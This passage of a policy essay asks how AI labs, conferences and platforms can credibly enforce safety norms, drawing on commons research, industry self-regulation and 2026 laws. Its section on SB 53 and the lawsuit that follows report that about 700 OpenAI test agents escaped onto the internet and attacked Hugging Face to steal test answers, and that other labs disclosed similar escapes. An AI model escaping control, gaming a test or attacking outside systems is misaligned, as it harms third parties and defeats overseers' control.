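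Amodei does fairly well on the first part of this test. In his July 2026 essay he called for "mandatory safety testing", which would apply to Anthropic too. He also wanted controls on chips and distillation, but these are weaker evidence of sincerity because they would mainly hold back competitors. In September, while Anthropic continued to build, he published another essay calling for slower development. That is consistent with wanting a slowdown that covers everyone, but less consistent with having loosened, seven months earlier, a promise to pause, unless he thinks promises by single companies are useless and only common rules will work. Kaplan's remarks suggest Anthropic believes something like this.

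Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in an essay on 14 July, for a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. According to Axios, the body would test models before release, and its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding. His own company would have to submit its models too, which counts in his favour. But the year before, Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, though nothing had prevented it from publishing on time.

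Many employees also want a rule that applies to everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow the automated development of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which gives the number as more than 1,100, describes the letter as a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" progress. The signatories went on working for the companies they wanted to slow down, but they were asking for an outside mechanism that could free their employers from the prisoner's dilemma.

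Some signs suggest that companies can slow down without one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, said in September that he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training during investigations, partly in response to the employees' concerns. A temporary pause for an investigation sets a company back less than an open-ended one and gives rivals less time to catch up. It still gives each company some evidence that the other will sometimes stop, which raises *q* in the assurance game.

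Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who also signed the 2023 letter, is impatient with people who warn about AI from inside these companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged employees who care most about safety to quit. OpenAI had meanwhile answered criticism from David Robinson, who had left its safety team, by saying it was strengthening its controls and did slow down when necessary. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for OpenAI's answer.

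Quitting removes the charge of complicity, and giving up a salary makes the employee's warning more credible. But it could also leave the company with fewer people who would object to a dangerous release. The employees who stay face a smaller version of their employers' problem. A company can replace one engineer who resigns, but it may have to delay its next model if several hundred resign together. An engineer who agrees with Bengio might therefore reasonably keep training models while waiting to see whether colleagues will leave too.

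## What makes informal sanctions credible

Resignation by colleagues is an informal sanction that an engineer might wait for even though it has no agreed terms. Nobody has said what the company would have to do to trigger it, how many people would join in, or what would persuade them to stay. Many informal sanctions on AI researchers have similar gaps, and each gap gives the target a way to dismiss the sanction.

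| What a credible sanction needs | The retort it answers |
|---|---|
| A norm stated before the offence | "Nobody told me" |
| Enforcers visibly bound by the norm | "You do it too" |
| Like cases treated alike | "You let others off" |
| A chance to answer | "You have the facts wrong" |
| Penalties that grow with repetition | "This is out of proportion" |
| Judges who gain nothing from the verdict | "You're doing this for yourself" |

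Of the objections people can raise to a sanction, only "you do it too" alleges hypocrisy, so an enforcer who has never broken the norm can still lose the argument on other grounds. The people who condemned Yannic Kilcher over GPT-4chan admitted that their field had no settled norms for such models. The NeurIPS reviewer who blamed a paper's authors for hidden text that the organisers had inserted could have learned of his mistake by asking them. Enforcers' own compliance may also need to be visible. The restriction that Faillo and colleagues tested in Trento raised contributions only when players could see what the better contributors gave.

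Feldman argues in *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?* that informal sanctions can be cheaper and somewhat more effective than legal ones, but are worse at ensuring fair procedure, sound evidence and proportionate punishment. Courts have worked on these problems for centuries, though some villages have solved them without courts.

### Shared pastures and canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that people managed together, some for hundreds of years. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared those that lasted with those that collapsed and identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share.

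| Ostrom's principle | A possible counterpart in AI research |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Saying which people and models a norm covers |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Lighter duties for a student's model than for a large company's |
| Users can help change the rules | Hobbyists help write a hosting platform's policy |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Reviewers' own papers go through the same checks |
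| Graduated sanctions | A correction first, and a ban only for repeated breaches |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | An appeal that ends before the conference starts |
| Governments let users organise themselves | Competition law lets companies agree on safety rules |
| Large systems are built from smaller ones | Conferences, universities and regulators each handle the cases that suit them |

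One of her examples is the irrigated farmland around Valencia, Spain. Farmers elect judges from among themselves, and the judges meet in public every Thursday to hear complaints about stolen or wasted water. The accused farmer can answer on the spot. The judges take water under the same rules, and the one who represents the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. This arrangement meets most of the requirements for a credible sanction at very little expense.

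Another of her cases fits less well. The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of every fine. This arrangement lasted for centuries, even though judges who profit from their verdicts are supposed to lose people's trust, probably because anyone could count the cows. In the American experiments by Alam and Rai, paying punishers also did almost no harm once a rule stopped them from fining people who had shared. A disinterested judge seems most necessary when the norm is vague or the facts are hard to check. A company that profits from its rival's embarrassment can still credibly say that a system card is missing, but not that the rival's safety tests were careless.

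Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's principles, though mostly from small communities living off natural resources. Törbel's villagers had to live beside one another for life, whereas a hobbyist can change usernames in a minute. And once somebody has copied a harmful model, a community can't restrict access to it.

### Punishment that needs a second person

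Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, tested a safeguard that ignored any punishment only one person wanted. They recruited 240 students at the University of Siena for a public goods game in which the computer sorted players into new groups of five every round and gave each player 20 tokens. Players went through ten rounds without punishment, then ten with it. Under the ordinary rule, a player could pay one token to take three from anyone in the group. Under the consensual rule, a fine took effect only if at least two players asked to fine the same person. A lone request cost nothing, and its target was not told about it.

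During the rounds with punishment, players gave 8.46 tokens on average under the consensual rule and 4.46 under the ordinary one. In the last round, players under the consensual rule earned 13 percent more than in the last round without punishment, while those under the ordinary rule earned 20 percent less.

The consensual rule blocked 73 percent of the punishment aimed at people who had given more than 15 tokens, but less than 6 percent of the punishment aimed at people who had given nothing. Many players wanted to fine freeloaders, but usually only one wanted to fine a generous player. Across all conditions, players who had ever tried to fine their group's top contributor gave 4.1 tokens on average, compared with 6.8 for everyone else. The rule therefore stopped much of the hypocritical punishment without anyone checking the punishers' records.

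The evidence is weaker than it would be with 240 independent students, because players mixed every round and everyone in a session influenced everyone else. There were only four sessions for each rule. Average contributions were 14.11, 11.26, 5.89 and 2.57 tokens in the consensual sessions, compared with 7.74, 5.14, 2.62 and 2.36 in the ordinary ones. Two sessions produced most of the gain, and a rank test on the eight averages can't rule out chance. The filter also depends on who is in the group. If most members think sharing is foolish, two of them can easily agree to punish a generous player.

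In a third condition, Casari and Luini let players see how much others had already fined someone before adding their own fine, but players hardly took this into account. People seem to want to punish the person themselves, regardless of the total. The same thing can happen online when hundreds of people each post a reasonable criticism of the same person, and together the criticisms become excessive. Requiring a second opinion before punishing someone protects the innocent, but somebody still has to decide how much punishment is enough.

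Enforcers can also discipline one another. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) had bystanders watch two players who could cooperate or cheat each other. British bystanders punished a cheat less when other bystanders were present. When they could also punish one another, they heavily fined bystanders who didn't punish cheats and those who fined honest players, and enforcement improved enough that cheating was no longer profitable. In India, bystanders punished less overall and fined one another mainly for not punishing cheats, and cheating remained profitable. A conference with reviewers from fifty countries therefore shouldn't rely on them to correct one another unprompted.

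### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US chemical manufacturers' association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required all its members to promise to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But each company assessed its own progress, the association didn't publish the results company by company, and no outsider checked the results. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it doesn't appear to have done so in the 1990s.

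*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the US government, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and adjusted for plant size and type. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size were also more likely to be members, which suggests that some wanted the label as cover.

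Companies weren't assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed in ways the data don't show. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that the programme reduced members' accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas the neighbours breathe much of the pollution. Perhaps members followed the codes that saved them money and neglected those that mostly benefited other people, which is the kind of norm that needs sanctions.

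After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, every US utility with a nuclear plant joined a new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO wrote detailed standards and sent teams to watch each plant at work. The teams included engineers on loan from other utilities, whose own plants would also be inspected. INPO then rated the plants and disclosed the ratings at a yearly meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so executives whose plants were badly run had to face peers who knew it. The public never saw the ratings. The utilities' shared insurance company required them to belong to INPO, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down.

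| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The company itself | Visiting teams, including other utilities' engineers |
| Who learned the result | The company and its association | Every chief executive in the industry |
| What a poor performer risked | Very little | Shame among peers, trouble with insurers, closure |
| Relations between members | Often competitors | Mostly regional monopolies |

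Even here, peer pressure alone wasn't enough. INPO spent years giving the Philadelphia Electric Company accurate warnings about its Peach Bottom plant, but the managers changed little. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

As his title suggests, Rees thinks the utilities cooperated because each was hostage to the worst of the others. Another accident anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country. But Bhopal also threatened the whole chemical industry, so shared danger can't be the full explanation. INPO also had inspectors, consequences and a few dozen members who seldom competed for customers, all of which Responsible Care lacked. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, leaving no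 non-members for comparison, and the regulator also became stricter after 1979.

Like the utilities, AI companies could all face harsh rules after a disaster at one of them, but they also compete fiercely, as the chemical companies do. Anthropic would be foolish to let an OpenAI engineer spend two weeks in its research offices, so an AI version of INPO would probably need full-time inspectors with no job at a rival to go back to.

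### Rules for academics

Conferences are the easiest place to start, because they already have members, rules and a penalty that matters. ICML told its reviewers in advance what they could lose. A conference could also publish short, anonymous summaries of its past decisions. An author penalized with the loss of a paper for not getting consent could then check whether earlier authors were treated the same way.

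A second reviewer would help in a case like that of Carla, the reviewer with the secret experiment. The conference could let any reviewer raise an ethical objection but require two to agree before it rejected a paper on those grounds. It could also ask both to file the consent procedures for their own latest studies, so Carla would have to lie in writing or step aside. Authors would get a week to reply, and someone who had taken no part in the decision would hear appeals. An author might have to publish a correction after a first careless omission and be banned for a year after a second.

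Conferences avoid appeals because they take time. NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers in 2026 with no normal right of appeal. If its detector wrongly flags one paper in a thousand, it would have accused about one innocent group among the 969 that submitted. That group could have appealed easily, but appeals in the other 177 cases would have been a nuisance. A conference could allow appeals only from authors who submit early drafts, which honest authors usually have.

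Ethics review happens before any offence, which makes it fairer than condemnation afterwards. But the Zurich researchers changed their plan after it was approved without seeking approval again. A panel could require researchers to report any change in what participants experience, and the university could publish the approved plan after the study so that outsiders could compare it with what was done.

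Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want universities, funders and conferences to be able to veto harmful uses of research, especially military ones. They would limit the veto to triggers set in advance and add collective decisions, appeals and protection against retaliation. These safeguards match several of Ostrom's principles. But they offer no evidence that the veto would work, and their mathematical model assumes that researchers show as much restraint as the veto demands.

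People who run these procedures need protection too. Particle physics collaborations may include hundreds of scientists but not be legal bodies, so a leader who expels someone for misconduct could be sued personally. Hansen, Smith and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Climate of the Field* that collaborations describe their sanctions openly and that funders advise on how to protect the leaders who apply them. Volunteers who organise AI workshops may also worry about being sued.

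### Rules for hobbyists

A hosting platform can sanction hobbyists much as a conference can sanction academics, as Hugging Face did when it disabled GPT-4chan. It can also escalate gradually, first putting a warning on the model's page, then restricting access, then removing the model, and finally banning the account. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the platform would have to skip the early steps, since a warning doesn't stop people from copying the model.

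Stating the rules clearly is easy and seems to work. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) randomly chose which discussions on Reddit's science forum would display the rules at the top. Newcomers' compliance rose by about eight percentage points, and more of them took part. Those rules concerned comments, which are easier to correct than a model that took three months to train, so a platform would do best to show its policy when someone creates a project, not when they upload the finished model.

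Hobbyists will also ask who wrote the rules. The deepfake developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed believed that anyone should be allowed to use free software for any purpose, and a policy drafted by professors and corporate lawyers would confirm their suspicions. A platform could invite its most active uploaders to draft the policy and elect some of the people who hear appeals. These uploaders might refuse to restrict open models in general but agree to ban fake nudes of real people. Hobbyists would probably comply more with that norm, though it would be narrower than many safety researchers want.

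Platforms gain from traffic, so they are usually biased towards leniency, especially for popular uploaders. Publishing the number of removals by type of offence and size of account would help outsiders spot favouritism. Platforms can't sanction a hobbyist who hosts a model on a private server, and for the few such models dangerous enough to matter, only the law has much chance of working.

### Audits, scores and whistleblowers

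Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to report favorably. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. It is still some of the best evidence that a disinterested judge changes what companies do, not just what people think of the judge.

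AI companies could likewise pay into a fund that assigns evaluators to each new model. An evaluator with no hope of repeat business would have less reason to soften a report. But few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for one of the companies or would like to.

Public scores work best when readers can check them. A company can dispute the weighting behind the Future of Life Institute's letter grades, but it would have much less to dispute in a list of how many days each company took to publish each system card. The list would also cover every company, including the critic's employer, so nobody would need to ask whether the critic was a hypocrite.

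When outsiders can't see a breach, the first warning usually has to come from an employee. That person is often complicit, having trained the model or signed off on the tests, so protecting only blameless employees would exclude the people who know most. Requiring two accusers would also silence a lone engineer with good evidence. One credible report should therefore be enough to start an inquiry, even where a penalty needs wider agreement.

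### What the law added in 2026

California's SB 53 made some of these norms enforceable in January 2026. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident, or follow its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so a rival can't use the law directly against a competitor. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. It must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems.

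A company can hardly claim ignorance of a promise it wrote itself, but holding it to that promise also gives it a reason to promise less. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while letting government bodies verify their claims.

Verification has been the weaker half. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. No state seems to have sued over the release. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. In August, a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet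 the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI thought it far from clear whether the laws of California, New York or Illinois required a report.

Lawmakers narrowed the law before passing it. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Those protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Ben, the engineer who argued for publishing system cards on time, might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

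On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, but under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while failing to follow its own internal policies. This is close to an accusation of hypocrisy, and a court is to decide whether it is true. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, after publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents.

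OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit with a charge of double standards. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta can reply that it was OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance, as it said when it served its subpoena on 30 September. Four non-profit groups had sued five developers together days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. That suit is hard to call selective, but the groups will have to prove their case against each company.

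In Europe, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise more than SB 53 requires. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, they must send regulators a report on its risks, and they must normally let independent outsiders test it. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and must not retaliate against employees who go to the regulator. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 in California.

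As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine under either law, so nobody can yet say how either would work against a company that contests enforcement.

Secrecy limits how much the new laws can help informal critics, who can't shame a company over reports they can't see. The public can't request the incident reports that companies file in California. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would receive them, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and that the state would produce its first report on incidents in 2027. Companies may, however, be franker in private, as the utilities were with INPO.

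### What the safeguards cost

Any procedure can be manipulated. The companies with the most at stake also have the most lawyers, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. Large companies may also favour strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI changed its position after the Hugging Face attack, and its motives could be sincere, self-interested or both. SB 53 limits the danger by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest companies.

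Capture can also happen without lobbying, because the experts are few and change jobs. Ziosi's co-authors and advisers include one person who has since joined Anthropic, one who has joined OpenAI, and one who now works for the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. They did the work before they moved, and the report lists the moves. Banning everyone with such ties would leave very few people who understand the subject, so requiring them to declare the ties and stay out of decisions about a recent or future employer seems more practical.

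Strict enforcement also discourages harmless research. Feldman warns of a chilling effect, in which people who are unsure what a rule requires do more than they need to. A student who hears how ICML punished dishonest reviewers may decline to review at all. A sociologist may drop a useful study of online abuse because the ethics panel takes four months. Clear rules and small first penalties reduce this effect, which is a reason to have them even if nobody accuses the enforcers of hypocrisy.

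Letting only blameless people judge others would probably do the most damage of any safeguard, though it is also the most tempting. Based on the Dutch survey by Gopalakrishna and colleagues, a university that excluded anyone who often used a questionable practice from judging such cases would lose more than half its judges. If it also required two judges to agree, only about 24 percent of randomly chosen pairs would qualify. The remaining judges would include the best liars, since nobody can check what people say about their own conduct.

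It makes more sense to separate reporting breaches from deciding penalties. Anyone should be able to report a breach, whatever their record, but someone who has committed the same offence and hasn't put it right shouldn't decide the penalty. Carla could still report an author, but somebody else would rule on the paper.

### Confessing first

Experiments by Jordan and colleagues on honest hypocrites suggest that critics who have broken the norm themselves usually do better to admit it before anyone else brings it up. Similarly, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found in *The effects of stealing thunder in criminal and civil trials* that mock jurors were more lenient toward a side that revealed a damaging fact about itself before its opponent could.

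These studies measured opinions, and none tested whether a confession makes listeners follow the norm. If every critic begins by admitting a breach, the confessions might even backfire by making breaches look normal, as the Petrified Forest sign about past thefts did. A confession should therefore be short and specific, call the breach wrong, and mention how common compliance is if the figures are good.

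Companies also have reason to hesitate because what they disclose can be used as evidence against them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and within four months the state was suing it. Bonta's complaint covers what OpenAI allegedly left out as well as what it did, but a cautious lawyer at another company might still conclude that it is safest to disclose nothing. Anthropic and Meta apparently disagreed, since they disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to look for such incidents or made admitting them less embarrassing.

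The US aviation regulator makes it easier for pilots to admit mistakes. If they accidentally break a rule and report it confidentially to NASA within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty, even if it learns of the breach in some other way. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. California could similarly reduce penalties for incidents that AI companies report promptly and keep full penalties for those they hide.

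Individual critics don't need a new law to make their criticism more credible. When Boaz Barak criticised xAI, he could have added that his own employer should have published a safety report for GPT-4.1. That would have taken one sentence, though it might have led to an awkward conversation at work.
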